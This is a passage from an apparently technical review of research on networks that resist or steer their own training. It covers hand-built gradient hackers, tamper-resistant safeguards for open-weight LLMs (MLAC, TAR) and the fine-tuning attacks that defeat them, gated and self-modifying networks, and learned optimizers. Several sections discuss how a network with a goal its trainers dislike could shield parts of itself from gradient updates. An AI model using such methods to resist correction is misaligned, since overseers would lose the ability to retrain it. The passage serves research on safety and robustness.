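Gao suspected saturation and suggested checking each ReLU's output. Pope found that the last ReLU layer received only negative numbers, whatever the input, so the output was just the final bias and no gradient reached any other weight. This explains the results of all three tests. A zero gradient produces no update at any learning rate and has no sign for resilient backpropagation to use, and smaller weights may not reactivate the units. Gao had expected the batch normalization weights to cause the saturation, but they did not.

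Before he knew the cause, Pope worried that nobody had foreseen such a simple way to protect part of a network. He took this as a bad sign for people's ability to predict learning processes, but his worry rested on an explanation he later gave up. Gao had predicted the saturation from the architecture before Pope checked for it.

Saturation also traps the outer loop. Once the last ReLU layer outputs zero for every input, both before and after retraining, the only nonzero entry in (I − ηH)∇M(θ′) is the one for the output bias, so the outer loop can only adjust the height of the flat line. It may have got stuck in this state after one of its wild jumps, so the 100,000 cycles are not evidence that it searched widely and found nothing better.

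The commenter gwern asked whether the network could learn any other function or was "just frozen". It was frozen, except for the height of its constant output. The task made this an ideal solution, because a network that ignores its input can output a constant perfectly. Gao thought the trick would fail for any other function. Pope agreed and said he had begun the reverse experiment, in which the network starts out producing the sine and has to resist retraining towards a constant. A silent ReLU layer would not help there, because the network has to pass information about x forward to produce a sine. Another commenter later asked him for the results, but the thread contains no reply.

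A later post, *Random alignment-related idea*, proposes a more demanding search, which would meta-learn a circuit that resists gradient updates. The search would cover many architectures and training settings and change which part is protected from run to run, so that a trick suited to a single network wouldn't be enough. Researchers could then study how the circuit worked. The post reports no experiment, and its author planned to spend only about a week on the idea.

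### Blocking one task in a small language model

Other researchers wanted resistant weights for a practical reason. Once a company publishes a model's weights, anyone can fine-tune the model for a harmful purpose. Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Destructing Models*, proposed to publish weights that are hard to adapt to a chosen harmful task but still work for legitimate ones. Their method, meta-learned adversarial censoring (MLAC), simulates the harmful fine-tuning in its inner loop. The outer loop minimizes

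L_d(θ) − (1/K) Σ L_h(θₖ),

where L_d is the loss on the desired task, L_h is the loss on the blocked task, and θₖ is the set of weights after k of the K simulated steps. The minus sign rewards weights from which fine-tuning on the blocked task goes badly.

Henderson and colleagues strengthen the simulated opponent by training its output layer and its learning rate to lower the blocked task's loss. MLAC also fits a simple correction to the model's answers before it measures the loss. Without the correction, a model choosing between two labels could get a very high loss by always giving the wrong one, but anyone could then recover the right answers by swapping the labels.

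The researchers tested the method on BERT-tiny, a very small language model, using professional biographies. The desired task was to identify each person's profession, and the blocked task was to identify their gender. They replaced all pronouns with "they" and "their", because otherwise even a randomly initialized network learned the blocked task to over 90 per cent accuracy from ten examples. After 50,000 steps of meta-training, they searched over 50 fine-tuning configurations for the one that best restored the blocked task, and repeated the search six times.

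At every amount of data tested, the MLAC model did about as well on gender as a network with random starting weights. An older method that removes information about gender without simulating any fine-tuning had no visible effect after fine-tuning. MLAC needed only 16 simulated steps, although the real fine-tuning lasted up to 1,000.

The MLAC model performed like a random network, which is a modest form of resistance because a random network can still learn, given enough data and computing power. The model had lost the head start that pretraining normally gives. Henderson and colleagues wanted to remove this head start so that an opponent would gain nothing by using the published model. They measured only how much data an opponent would need and left computing power for later work.

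Unlike Pope's network, the model could still learn something useful. With few examples, it learned to identify professions better than either the original BERT-tiny or a random network. But Henderson and colleagues point out that meta-training had included this task. They take the result as evidence that weights can block one task and still be fine-tuned for another, and they leave open whether the model could still be trained on tasks outside meta-training.

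They expected such weights to put the blocked task at a poor local optimum or a saddle point while leaving the desired task easy to improve. A hand-built network with four weights can do this. Its output is u₁v₁x₁ + u₂v₂x₂, with starting weights u₁ = v₁ = 0 and u₂ = v₂ = 1. Training on the input (1, 0) changes nothing, because every slope is zero, while training on (0, 1) works normally. The selectivity is real, but the network's output doesn't depend on x₁ to begin with. It's also fragile, because u₁ and v₁ are at the same kind of saddle point as the all-zero two-weight network, and training soon escapes it after a small disturbance.

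### TAR and larger models

Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, applied the idea to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a language model with eight billion weights. Their method, Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR), starts from a model with an ordinary safeguard and then minimizes

λR(T(θ)) + C(θ),

averaged over many simulated fine-tuning runs T. R measures how far the safeguard has failed after the run, and λ sets how much this counts. C is meant to preserve the model's general abilities. It adds the usual loss on harmless text to a penalty for changing the model's internal activations on that text.

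In one version, the safeguard removes knowledge that could help someone make weapons. The most obvious choice for R is the negative of the opponent's loss, as in MLAC. When Tamirisa and colleagues tried this, the opponent's loss rose sharply in the first few simulated steps but stayed low in the later ones. When they instead rewarded high entropy, meaning that the model spreads its predictions evenly over all possible words, the opponent's loss stayed high throughout the simulated run.

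TAR uses the first-order approximation, so its outer steps treat the opponent's updates as fixed. They make the model worse at the forbidden subject at the points that simulated fine-tuning reaches, without calculating how the starting weights could shrink those updates. This suggests that the protection might depend on which points the simulation visited, though the updates could still shrink as a side effect. Simulated runs of 64 steps protected the model for longer than runs of 8, 16 or 32.

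Tamirisa and colleagues tested each safeguard against up to 26 kinds of fine-tuning, most of them 500 steps long. The table gives average accuracy, in per cent, on multiple-choice questions, where guessing would score 25. The earlier method shown is LLMU, which resisted fine-tuning best among the four they compared with TAR.

| Blocked subject | Undefended model | LLMU after fine-tuning | TAR before fine-tuning | TAR after fine-tuning | Other subjects, undefended and with TAR |
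|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | 70.5 | 61.3 | 28.1 | 35.2 | 67.3 and 54.7 |
| Chemical security | 47.8 | 44.3 | 28.4 | 27.1 | 68.2 and 56.5 |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4 | 41.3 | 23.6 | 28.6 | 68.2 and 60.7 |

In these tests TAR was far more durable than the earlier methods, but it lowered scores on unrelated subjects by an average of 10.6 percentage points before anyone had tampered with the model (last column). A smaller λ reduced both this loss and the protection. With λ at 1 instead of 4, the biosecurity model scored 62.5 per cent on other subjects, and its biosecurity score after fine-tuning was 39.9.

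The protection also depended on which kinds of fine-tuning the simulation included. When Tamirisa and colleagues left out one kind that had defeated an earlier version, the model scored 58.7 per cent on biosecurity after that kind of fine-tuning. Including it lowered the score to 29.7 per cent. They saw this as a sign that developers could patch weaknesses, but developers would have to find each one first.

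A second version of TAR protects the model's tendency to refuse harmful requests. After fine-tuning, 72.5 per cent of attempts to get a harmful answer from an ordinary Llama model succeeded, compared with 63.9 per cent for the TAR model according to the paper's table, or 61.7 per cent according to its text. The TAR model's score for conversation fell from 8.1 to 6.3 out of 10. This was TAR's weakest result, but it is the closest of these experiments to the case in Hubinger's story, because refusing is something the model actively does, while MLAC and the other version of TAR protect the absence of an ability.

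### Selective resistance or a broken model

Pope's network resisted training because its weights hardly changed. Fine-tuning does change a TAR model's weights, but on a forbidden subject the changes restore only a little of the lost ability and sometimes reduce it further.

In one experiment, Tamirisa and colleagues skipped the initial safeguard and applied only the meta-learning stage, which left the model with a biosecurity score of 47.3 per cent. Fine-tuning meant to restore its knowledge instead lowered the average score to 35.5 per cent. When they fine-tuned a full TAR model on biosecurity text, it spread its predictions almost evenly over its whole vocabulary for about the first 200 steps. Over 1,000 steps, its loss never fell below 7, while a model protected by LLMU recovered in fewer than 20 steps.

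Tamirisa and colleagues say that where TAR kept biosecurity scores low after fine-tuning, scores on other subjects were also low. They consider this acceptable because the attacker is the one who wants a useful model at the end. But they warn that an honest user could accidentally ruin a model if some forbidden material got into the training data.

TAR models could still learn from clean data. Tamirisa and colleagues fine-tuned two of them on economics texts. The biosecurity model's score on economics questions rose from 59.7 to 64.7 per cent, while its biosecurity score rose only from 28.1 to 30.1. The chemical-security model's economics score rose from 58.6 to 62.8, while its score on chemical security, the subject it was meant to block, fell from 28.4 to 27.5. TAR's resistance is therefore partly selective, whereas Pope's was not selective at all.

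The economics test was gentle, though, with a learning rate of 0.000002, a tenth of the rate in the 1,000-step biosecurity test. It also had no undefended model for comparison, so some of the improvement may have come from recovering general ability that TAR had removed. A stricter test would fine-tune the TAR model and the original on many harmless subjects with the same settings, and compare how much each learned.

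### How long the protection lasts

In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024) re-examined TAR and found that its resistance after 1,000 steps depended on the order of the training examples. Tamirisa and colleagues confirmed this and found a fault in the software they had used, which overrode their choice of random seed. As a result, their tests had used only orders that the simulated opponent had already used, which accounted for part of the original result. With the fault corrected, the protection was consistent for 500 steps in nearly all their tests and variable after that.

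Other defences are just as sensitive to chance. One, RepNoise, pushes a model's internal response to harmful text towards random noise. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) compares it with a newer method, BECON, by fine-tuning both on harmful data with three random seeds. After 20 epochs (passes through the data), RepNoise had harmfulness scores of 15.7, 44.4 and 36.9, while BECON's were between 24.6 and 27.5. RepNoise would have looked better if only the first seed had been tested, but it did worse than BECON on the other two.

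A defence that works reliably for a fixed number of steps may fail if somebody keeps training. In *A Few Steps Further*, Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026) applied six defences to four language models and fine-tuned each on harmful data for three epochs, at three learning rates. They scored the models' answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, with higher scores for more useful answers. In all 72 runs with a defended model, the score ended higher than it started. The rise averaged 0.372 and ranged from 0.022 to 0.520. On Llama-3.1 at the highest learning rate, the six defended models ended between 0.515 and 0.527, compared with 0.528 for the undefended model.

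Zloczower and colleagues did not test TAR or MLAC, but they group both with two defences they did test, Booster and CTRAP, because all four train against a simulated opponent. They argue that these defences cover only the region the simulation reached, and that enough further training will take the model outside it. The argument fits what happened to TAR after 500 steps. But Booster and CTRAP simulate a single step and TAR simulates 64, so their failure is only indirect evidence about how soon TAR would fail.

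The study's authors acknowledge that each run used one seed and that all runs used the same dataset. The results also varied between models. A defence called VAA kept the harmfulness score of a model named Zephyr below 0.07 throughout, but the defended model's average accuracy on general questions was 0.425, compared with 0.664 for the original. On another model, Qwen3, VAA let harmfulness rise, but accuracy fell from 0.455 to 0.255 during the attack, which would leave an attacker with a poor model. On Llama-2, by contrast, a defence called Vaccine failed while accuracy rose.

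Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, tested TAR and SEAM, a defence designed to make harmful fine-tuning damage the model's general abilities. They found that people could get harmful answers from models with either defence without any fine-tuning, in 16 to 96 per cent of cases depending on the model and the test. They attribute this to harmful knowledge that the models acquired in pretraining and that the defences never removed. TAR's refusal version aims only to make a model resist gradient steps, which a model can do while still having the harmful knowledge.

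Against fine-tuning itself, TAR did best of the five defences that Kuo and colleagues compared. It cut the rate of harmful answers on Llama-3.1-8B from 76.6 to 50.4 per cent. But before any attack, the TAR model scored only 47.4 per cent on a general knowledge test, compared with 68.0 for the original model and 63.0 for SEAM. Kuo and colleagues trained their own TAR models, so this loss isn't limited to the ones that Tamirisa and colleagues made.

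*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) provides the broadest comparison. It subjected 21 models to nine kinds of tampering and searched for the most damaging settings of each, counting only those that lowered the model's accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, by no more than a tenth. This condition matters for judging TAR, because without it a defence that merely breaks the model would be hard to tell from one that works. The TAR model released by its developers scored 0.12 lower on worst-case harmfulness than the undefended Llama, which scored 0.88. However, even before tampering, its accuracy on MMLU-Pro was about 0.18, compared with about 0.45 for the undefended model. Failure to follow the required answer format explained 8 percentage points of the difference, and wrong answers explained the rest.

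Hossain and colleagues also built new TAR models. The average harmfulness score after malicious tampering fell from 0.85 to 0.79 on one of three base models and didn't improve on the other two. They cite a review in which Casper and colleagues observe that developers of such defences often report resistance to thousands of fine-tuning steps, while outside testers have confirmed only several hundred.

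Hossain and colleagues found protection more easily against weaker attacks. When they limited fine-tuning to 64 steps with little harmful data, and tuned another implementation of TAR for that case, the harmfulness score on Llama-3-8B-Instruct fell from 0.39 to 0.22. Against full-strength fine-tuning, the score was at least 0.82 for every version of the defence they tried in that experiment.

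## Learned optimizers and networks in which one part controls how another learns

MLAC and TAR adjust the whole model, without assigning the resistance to any particular part of it. In other designs, one set of weights learns a task and another set, the controller, determines how the first set changes. The controller can be inside the network, as a gate or an extra layer, or outside it, as a trained replacement for SGD.

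These systems show that a trained function can have detailed control over learning. They more closely resemble a network that protects itself when training can also change the controller. Engineers often freeze the controller, which a network in ordinary training can't do for itself.

### How a gate controls learning

A gate is a number that multiplies a unit's output. If the unit's output is h, its gate is g and its outgoing weight is v, the unit adds vgh to the network's output. If e is the slope of the loss with respect to the network's output, the slope for v is egh. The slope for a weight that feeds the unit is evg times the rate at which h changes with that weight. Both slopes contain g, so for the same e, a gate of 0.1 makes them a tenth as large as a gate of 1 does. Lowering the gate therefore reduces the unit's contribution to the output and also slows learning in its incoming and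 outgoing weights, and a gate of zero stops that learning.

Gates that depend on the input can protect what a network has learned on one task while it learns another. Suppose a network has two hidden units that always output 1, with outgoing weights that start at 0. It must output 1 on task A and −1 on task B. Without gates, its output is the same on both tasks, so once it has learned B it also outputs −1 on A. Now multiply the two units' outputs by gates of 0.9 and 0.1 on task A, and 0.1 and 0.9 on task B. If the network learns A completely and then learns B completely, its output on A ends at 0.73. With gates of exactly 1 and 0, it would stay at 1.

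The gate has its own slope, evh, so training changes it unless someone freezes it, just as training changed the weight a in the two-weight network. If a sigmoid produces the gate, saturation partly protects it from change when it is almost fully open or closed. But the weights that compute a gate usually serve many inputs, so a step that improves the gate for a new task can make it worse for an old one.

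### A gate that limits forgetting

A neural network that learns tasks one after another usually forgets how to do the earlier ones, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. In *Learning to Continually Learn*, Beaulieu, Frati and colleagues (2020) used meta-learning to find gates that prevent this. Their system, ANML, feeds the same image to two networks. The prediction network classifies the image, and the gating network produces a number between 0 and 1 for each value that enters the prediction network's last layer. ANML then multiplies each value by its number.

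The images came from Omniglot, a collection of 1,623 handwritten characters. In the inner loop, the prediction network took 20 SGD steps on a single character. The outer loop then measured the error on that character and on 64 images sampled from all the meta-training characters, and adjusted the starting weights of both networks to reduce that error. The outer loop therefore favoured gates that let the prediction network learn one character without forgetting the others.

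After 20,000 outer steps, Beaulieu and colleagues had ANML learn up to 600 new characters in sequence, from 15 images each. It took one step on each image, or 9,000 steps in the longest sequence. It then correctly classified 63.8 per cent of unseen images of the 600 characters, compared with less than 0.2 per cent for guessing. An earlier method called OML, which has the same outer objective but no gates, scored 18.2 per cent, or 44.2 per cent when only its last layer could learn. ANML scored 71 per cent when it received the same images in mixed order, which removes the problem of forgetting, so learning in sequence reduced its accuracy relatively little.

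On a typical image, about 53 per cent of the values entering the last layer were active before gating and about 6 per cent after it. Different images left different values active. A weight's gradient is proportional to the value it multiplies, so each training step changed only a small part of the last layer.

Part of the improvement comes from useful information that the gates pass forward, rather than from their control over learning. A simple classifier could identify the characters 70.9 per cent of the time from the gate values alone. Beaulieu and colleagues consider this second role essential, arguing that storing two skills in separate parts of a network doesn't help if both parts act on the output at once.

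During the 9,000 steps, the gating network and most of the prediction network were frozen. Beaulieu and colleagues also tested what happens when SGD can change more of the system:

| Parts that SGD could change | Accuracy after 600 characters (per cent) |
|---|---|
| Last layer of the prediction network | 63.8 |
| All of the prediction network | 31.5 |
| All of the prediction network and the last layer of the gating network | 24.7 |

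When SGD could change every part of the network, ANML outperformed standard OML only on sequences of up to about 100 characters. Most of the drop in the table happened while the gating network was still frozen, because the features it gated had changed. Letting SGD also change the gating network's last layer added another seven percentage points to the drop.

The gate was thus fragile, but the outer loop never penalized it for deteriorating under SGD, because the gate was frozen in every inner run. The experiment therefore leaves open whether meta-learning could find a gate that keeps working when SGD updates it. *Meta-Learning with Sparse Experience Replay for Lifelong Language Learning* (2020) later extended the method to language tasks, using a gating network built on BERT that was also fixed in the inner loop.

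### Layers that reshape the gradients of others

*Meta-Learning with Warped Gradient Descent* (Flennerhag, Rusu and colleagues, 2019) describes WarpGrad, a method that uses whole layers to control how a network learns. It places "warp layers" between the network's ordinary layers. Only the ordinary layers change while the network learns a task. Their gradients travel back through the warp layers, and each warp layer multiplies the gradient by its own matrix of derivatives.

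A small linear example shows the effect. Two trainable weights, w₁ and w₂, start at 0, and a frozen warp layer turns them into the outputs w₁ + w₂ and w₂. The targets are 1 and 0, so only the first output is wrong. Without the warp layer, each weight would be an output, and a gradient step at a learning rate of 0.1 would change the outputs to 0.1 and 0. With the layer, the slope of the error is −1 for both weights, so both rise to 0.1 and the outputs become 0.2 and 0.1. The warp layer makes the first output move twice as far and also moves the second away from its target.

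If T is the matrix of the warp layer and e is the list of slopes of the loss with respect to the outputs, the step changes the outputs by

−ηTTᵀe

instead of −ηe. Engineers call a matrix that transforms gradients in this way a preconditioner. The matrix A in the construction of Bakman and colleagues did something similar, but they absorbed it and its inverse into layers that training could change.

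As long as T is invertible, a linear warp layer like this one creates no new place for training to stop, because the slopes for the ordinary weights are Tᵀe, which is zero only if e is zero. In the example, further steps bring the outputs to 1 and 0. The layer can still change the speed and route of learning, and in a larger network perhaps also which minimum training reaches. If T isn't invertible, the layer can block some changes. Nonlinear warp layers can have flat regions that do the same, and the convergence argument of Flennerhag and colleagues excludes such degenerate cases.

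The outer loop trains the warp layers by sampling points from many training runs and measuring how the next step from each point affects a second loss. This avoids differentiating through an entire run. The second loss can differ from the one the ordinary layers learn from, so a designer can make plain gradient steps on one objective also serve another.

Flennerhag and colleagues used this freedom to reduce forgetting. They split the inputs between −5 and 5 into five intervals and trained a network to fit a curve on one interval at a time, with 20 steps for each. The network's own loss covered only the current interval, but the outer loss also covered all the earlier ones. On new curves, the network learned each interval and kept most of what it had learned before. Its error on earlier intervals jumped when a new interval began, then partly fell again, even though it no longer received data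 from them.

In another experiment, the ordinary layers started from fixed random weights, so only the warp layers could carry anything over from meta-training. The task was to tell apart the characters of an unfamiliar alphabet. Plain SGD reached 40.1 per cent accuracy, and KFAC, an optimizer that estimates curvature, reached 58.2. Linear warp layers reached 68.0 and nonlinear ones 81.3. As with ANML, though, part of the gain may come from the forward pass, because a warp layer trained on other alphabets can supply good features for recognizing characters, whatever it does to the gradients.

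The warp layers were frozen in all these tests. Flennerhag and colleagues came closest to an exposed controller in a task where an agent repeatedly had to find a goal in a maze. A recurrent network (one that carries information from one time step to the next) chose the agent's moves, and a second recurrent network scaled the first one's weights. In the WarpGrad version, the second network changed only once for every 30 updates of the first. When it changed at every update, the agent did worse but still learned.

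In the maze experiment, both networks learned from the same reward, so nothing in training favored disabling the controller. The results suggest that a slowly changing controller helps, but they can't show whether a controller would survive training that favored disabling it.

### A network that rewrites its own weights

In the 1990s, Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed removing the separation between the part of a network that controls and the part that is controlled. He described a recurrent network with special inputs and outputs for reading and changing any of its own weights. Each weight had a number, and the network could select a weight to change by specifying its number in binary.

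Few people tested such networks in practice. Irie, Schlag and colleagues (2022), in *A Modern Self-Referential Weight Matrix That Learns to Modify Itself*, designed a version that changes many weights at a time. At each step the matrix W receives an input x and produces four things:

y, k, q, β = Wφ(x).

Here y is the layer's ordinary output, k is a key that selects what to change, q is a query that selects what to change it to, and β sets the size of the change. The function φ turns a list of numbers into positive numbers that add up to 1. The matrix then looks up its present response to the key, v̄ = Wφ(k), and its response to the query, v = Wφ(q), and changes itself by

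W ← W + σ(β)(v − v̄)φ(k)ᵀ,

where σ is the sigmoid. This moves the response to the key towards the response to the query.

Suppose φ(k) puts all its weight on the first position, φ(q) puts all its weight on the second, and σ(β) is 0.5. Then v̄ is the first column of W and v is the second, and the update replaces the first column with the average of the two. Some rows of W produce y and others produce k, q and β, so the same update changes both the network's answers and how it will modify itself later. In practice, Irie and colleagues use four values of β, one for each of these groups of rows.

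The network makes these changes without a gradient as it processes a sequence of inputs. Gradient descent trains only the starting matrix, W₀, by backpropagating through the self-modifications. In the experiments with games, the matrix returned to W₀ at the start of each episode. The network therefore has a lot of control over its short-term changes, but SGD can still freely change W₀, which determines how the network modifies itself.

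Irie and colleagues compared the self-modifying network with DeltaNet, a related design in which a slow network writes the weights of a fast one but doesn't itself change while processing a sequence. They tested both on learning new image categories from a few examples. With five examples per category from Mini-ImageNet, a collection of photographs, the self-modifying network scored 61.4 per cent and DeltaNet 62.7. When the images switched from handwritten characters to photographs partway through a sequence, the self-modifying network did better on the photographs, with 53.3 per cent against 50.4.

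In a test on six video games, the self-modifying network scored 20.0 on new levels and DeltaNet scored 18.6, a difference smaller than the usual spread between results. A version without self-modification scored 15.3. When Irie and colleagues cleared the network's changes every 50 steps, its score dropped to 16.1, so the changes had to accumulate to be useful.

Exposing the controller did little or no harm here, though it clearly hurt ANML. One likely reason is that the outer loop trained W₀ with self-modification switched on, so it could avoid starting weights that led the matrix to ruin itself. The matrix also generated its own changes, which is much safer than changing it to reduce an outside loss that would fall if the controller stopped working. *Metalearning Continual Learning Algorithms* (2023) later used the same kind of matrix for continual learning, and describes W₀ as encoding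 a "seed" algorithm for self-modification.

### Replacing SGD with a trained network

A learned optimizer is a controller outside the network. Engineers still compute the gradient by backpropagation, but a trained function m, with its own weights ψ, decides what to do with it:

(u, s) ← m(∇L(θ), s; ψ), then θ ← θ + u.

The update is u, and s is a memory that the optimizer carries from one step to the next. Gradient descent is the special case in which u is always −η∇L(θ) and there is no memory. In general, u need not point downhill. A learned optimizer could leave some of a network's weights unchanged or push them the wrong way, even if the network had no unusual properties. Flennerhag and colleagues mention the lack of a convergence guarantee as a weakness of updates that a network produces directly.

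In *Learning to learn by gradient descent by gradient descent*, Andrychowicz, Denil and colleagues (2016) used LSTMs, a type of recurrent network, as optimizers. These beat standard hand-designed optimizers on the tasks they were trained for, and also worked well on new tasks with a similar structure. An optimizer with a single learned weight ψ, whose update is u = −ψ∇L(θ), shows why the similarity matters. If every meta-training task has the loss ½(θ − c)², with a different target c each time, the best value is ψ = 1, which reaches any target in one step. On the steeper loss 2(θ − c)², the same optimizer overshoots, and each step leaves it three times as far from the target as before.

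*Tasks, stability, architecture, and compute* (2020) describes the learned optimizers of the time as brittle and bad at generalizing, and attributes this partly to too few meta-training tasks. Metz, Harrison and colleagues (2022) tried to fix this on a much larger scale with VeLO, a learned optimizer they trained on many kinds of network, using about 4,000 months of computing on Google's TPU chips. VeLO runs an LSTM for each group of weights in the target network, such as the matrix of one layer, and the LSTM generates a small network that computes the update for every weight in the group.

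Metz and colleagues report that on more than 14 per cent of their test tasks, Adam needed over 16 times as many steps as VeLO to reach the same loss, even though they had tuned Adam's learning rate for each task. They also describe VeLO as having no settings to tune, but *Is Scaling Learned Optimizers Worth It?* (2023), an outside evaluation, points out that users must tell VeLO in advance how many steps the training will last. VeLO uses this number to estimate how much training remains. VeLO's weights stay fixed while it trains a network, though its memory changes.

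More recent work has extended the idea to reinforcement learning, where a rule must determine what an agent learns from its rewards as well as how far to move its weights. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2020) used meta-learning to find a complete rule of this kind, including what the agent should learn to predict. Its much stronger successor, DiscoRL, which Oh and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2025, uses a meta-learned network to supply targets for the agent's learning. According to *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation* (2026), the released version, Disco103, matched or beat human-designed rules on Atari, ProcGen and Crafter games.

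Finding such a rule takes a lot of experience. *GREMLIN* (2026), which follows the same procedure on a smaller scale, reports that DiscoRL trained each agent for 20 million to 200 million steps before replacing it with a new one. An earlier version of the rule, Disco57, needed about 34 billion steps across 57 Atari games. *GREMLIN* used about 225 million steps on randomly generated games, then froze its rules and tested them on new agents.

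*From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation* treats it as an open question how Disco103, a rule that works for a single agent, behaves when the agent has a teammate that is also learning. The rule may not carry over, because a teammate may change in response to the agent's updates, whereas the game's rules and rewards in single-agent training don't.

### Optimizers that train each other

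Researchers usually train learned optimizers with Adam or another hand-designed method. In a final test, *Tasks, stability, architecture, and compute* used a finished learned optimizer to train new ones from scratch. The finished optimizer stayed fixed during this training.

Metz, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *Training Learned Optimizers with Randomly Initialized Learned Optimizers*, removed both the hand-designed optimizer and the fixed one. They started with ten learned optimizers with random weights and had them update one another. The system had three levels:

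- At the bottom, a learned optimizer trained ordinary networks on tasks such as classifying images and modelling language.
- In the middle, another member of the population updated that optimizer's weights to make it better at these tasks.
- At the top, a selection procedure decided which optimizers to keep and which ones they should train.

About every three hours, the selection procedure compared two randomly chosen optimizers on 100 tasks. It kept the weights of the better one, together with the optimizer that had been training it. Half the time, it then assigned a different trainer at random.

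At first, the optimizers learned slowly or their training diverged, because random networks were updating other random networks. After several days, some matched Adam with a single learning rate for all tasks. Progress sped up because better optimizers were better at training other optimizers. By the end of the ten-day run, which used a cluster with 500,000 processor cores, the optimizers outperformed Adam with a learning rate tuned separately for each task. Metz and colleagues measured this on the same tasks they used for training.

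In this system, the controllers are fully exposed, and they improve rather than deteriorate. But people wrote the selection procedure and chose the tasks used to measure success, and none of the optimizers could change either. An optimizer that always returned zero would preserve whatever it was training, so the optimizers it trained would stop improving and would tend to lose the comparisons. The feedback loop therefore favors optimizers that train others well over those that merely preserve themselves or others.

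### A learned optimizer is not the same as a mesa-optimizer

A network is called a "learned optimizer" because of its job and a "mesa-optimizer" because it works by internal search. A network can be either one without being the other. A network that chooses chess moves by searching ahead would be a mesa-optimizer even if its weights never changed again. VeLO's small networks turn information about gradients into updates, which a function can do without comparing possible outcomes or representing a goal.

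The boundary is less clear for a learned optimizer and its training loop taken together. Like SGD, they search for weights with a low loss, but the loss comes from outside, and engineers can replace it without changing the optimizer.

A learned optimizer can meet its training objective without giving its designers what they wanted. *Understanding and correcting pathologies in the training of learned optimizers* (2018) reports that an optimizer trained to reduce the loss on training data did so faster than existing methods, but the resulting networks did poorly on new data. The training objective is enough to explain this result, without a hidden goal. A second version, trained on validation loss instead, did better on new data.

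A gradient hacker would also have much less power than a learned optimizer. It could influence an update only through the network's outputs and gradients, while a learned optimizer computes the update directly. VeLO and DiscoRL therefore do not demonstrate gradient hacking. Both show that trained functions can effectively guide how weights change, but engineers designed the training process to use them for that purpose.

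The self-referential matrix comes closer to combining the two ideas, because the part that makes the changes is inside the network being changed. Irie and colleagues cite Hubinger's paper to warn that the matrix's changes aren't guaranteed to preserve its training objective in the long run. Their experiments didn't test this, and resetting the matrix to W₀ at the start of each episode limits how far it could drift from that objective.

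### When training can change the controller

Freezing ANML's gates or WarpGrad's extra layers has the same effect as the stop-gradient operations described earlier, and removes the problem that made most hand-built gradient hackers fail. The learned optimizers avoid this problem because their weights lie outside the network they train.

Gradient descent can change even a learning rate if the rate is made trainable. In *Gradient Descent: The Ultimate Optimizer*, Chandra, Meijer and colleagues (2019) proposed learning such settings by gradient descent, then learning the settings of that process in the same way, and so on for any number of levels. They found that the more levels they added, the less the results depended on the values chosen at the top level.

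In the simplest case, with one extra level, let θ′ be the weights after one gradient step from θ. By the chain rule, the slope of the new loss with respect to the learning rate is

−∇L(θ′) · ∇L(θ).

The learning rate therefore rises when two successive gradients point in similar directions. If the learning rate is zero, the weights don't move, so the two gradients are identical and the slope of the loss with respect to the learning rate is minus the squared length of the gradient. For the loss ½(θ − 3)² at θ = 0, the slope is −9, and one step at a second-level rate of 0.01 raises the learning rate from 0 to 0.09. A learning rate of zero therefore protects the weights for only one step, as a weight of zero did for its neighbour in the two-weight network.

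The self-modifying matrix and the population of optimizers kept working despite such exposure because changes to their controllers served the same objective as changes to the rest of the system. But if a network had a goal its trainers disliked, training could lower the loss by weakening its controller. Of the controllers described so far, only Abbe and Sandon's circuit is safe from this over many steps without anyone freezing it, and it depends on units whose output is exactly flat over some range of inputs.

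Researchers could use meta-learning to search for a less artificial example. They could repeat the ANML experiment but let SGD update the gating network in every inner run, on tasks where opening the wrong gates would reduce the immediate loss. The outer loop would then reward gates that stay useful anyway. TAR's inner loop already updates the whole model, but TAR has no separate controller, so it is hard to find out what survives and why. With a separate gating network, researchers could measure directly how much the controller changed and whether it still controlled anything.

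## Models trained with their own future updates in view

ANML's designers froze its gates whenever the network learned something new, and TAR's developers wanted later training to fail. Since 2025, other researchers have tried to make language models that change well when updated later. They use the outer loop as part of building the model, to produce useful weights rather than to prove that unusual ones exist.

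### Starting weights for a model that keeps learning

A language model usually stops learning when its developers release it. In test-time training, it keeps taking gradient steps while in use. It predicts each token (a word or piece of a word) in the text it is reading, then updates its weights to predict better. This stores information from the text in the weights, so the model doesn't have to look back over the whole text for each new token.

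Ordinary pretraining doesn't prepare a model for this, because it minimizes the loss of weights that will stay fixed. Tandon, Dalal and colleagues (2025), in *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context*, choose the starting weights W₀ for the loss the model will have as it updates. If ℓₜ is the loss on token t, ordinary pretraining minimizes the average of ℓₜ(W₀). Their outer loop minimizes the average of ℓₜ(Wₜ₋₁), where

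Wₜ = Wₜ₋₁ − η∇ℓₜ(Wₜ₋₁).

The outer loop differentiates through these updates, as the exact version of MAML does.

A model with one weight, w, shows why the two objectives can have different best starting points. Suppose the loss is ½w² on half of all texts and (w − 3)² on the other half. The model takes one gradient step on a text, at a learning rate of 0.5, before the outer loop measures its loss. This step halves w on the first kind of text, but on the second kind it takes w to 3 from any starting point.

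| Starting w | Average loss before the step | Average loss after the step |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.5 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 4.5 | 0 |

Ordinary training would choose 2, while meta-learning would choose 0, which is three times as bad before the update step but perfect after it. Meta-learning can therefore choose a starting point that produces errors, as long as the update will quickly correct them.

Tandon and colleagues first tested the method on a small language model without attention layers, which could see only the current token. Test-time training helped only slightly when the model started from ordinary weights, but when it started from meta-learned weights, it did almost as well as a model with full attention. In models with three billion weights, the method matched full attention's performance as texts grew longer, and at 128,000 tokens it ran 2.7 times as fast.

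During use, gradient steps change only the MLP layers (the ordinary layers of units between the attention layers) in the last quarter of the model. Each block in that quarter also has a second, frozen MLP layer to protect knowledge from pretraining. The developers froze the attention, embedding and normalization layers because updating them made the outer loop unstable. *GradLev* (2026) describes a similar division for test-time updates in general. Engineers again protect the controller by keeping the slow weights, including any learned settings of the update rule, fixed once the model is in use.

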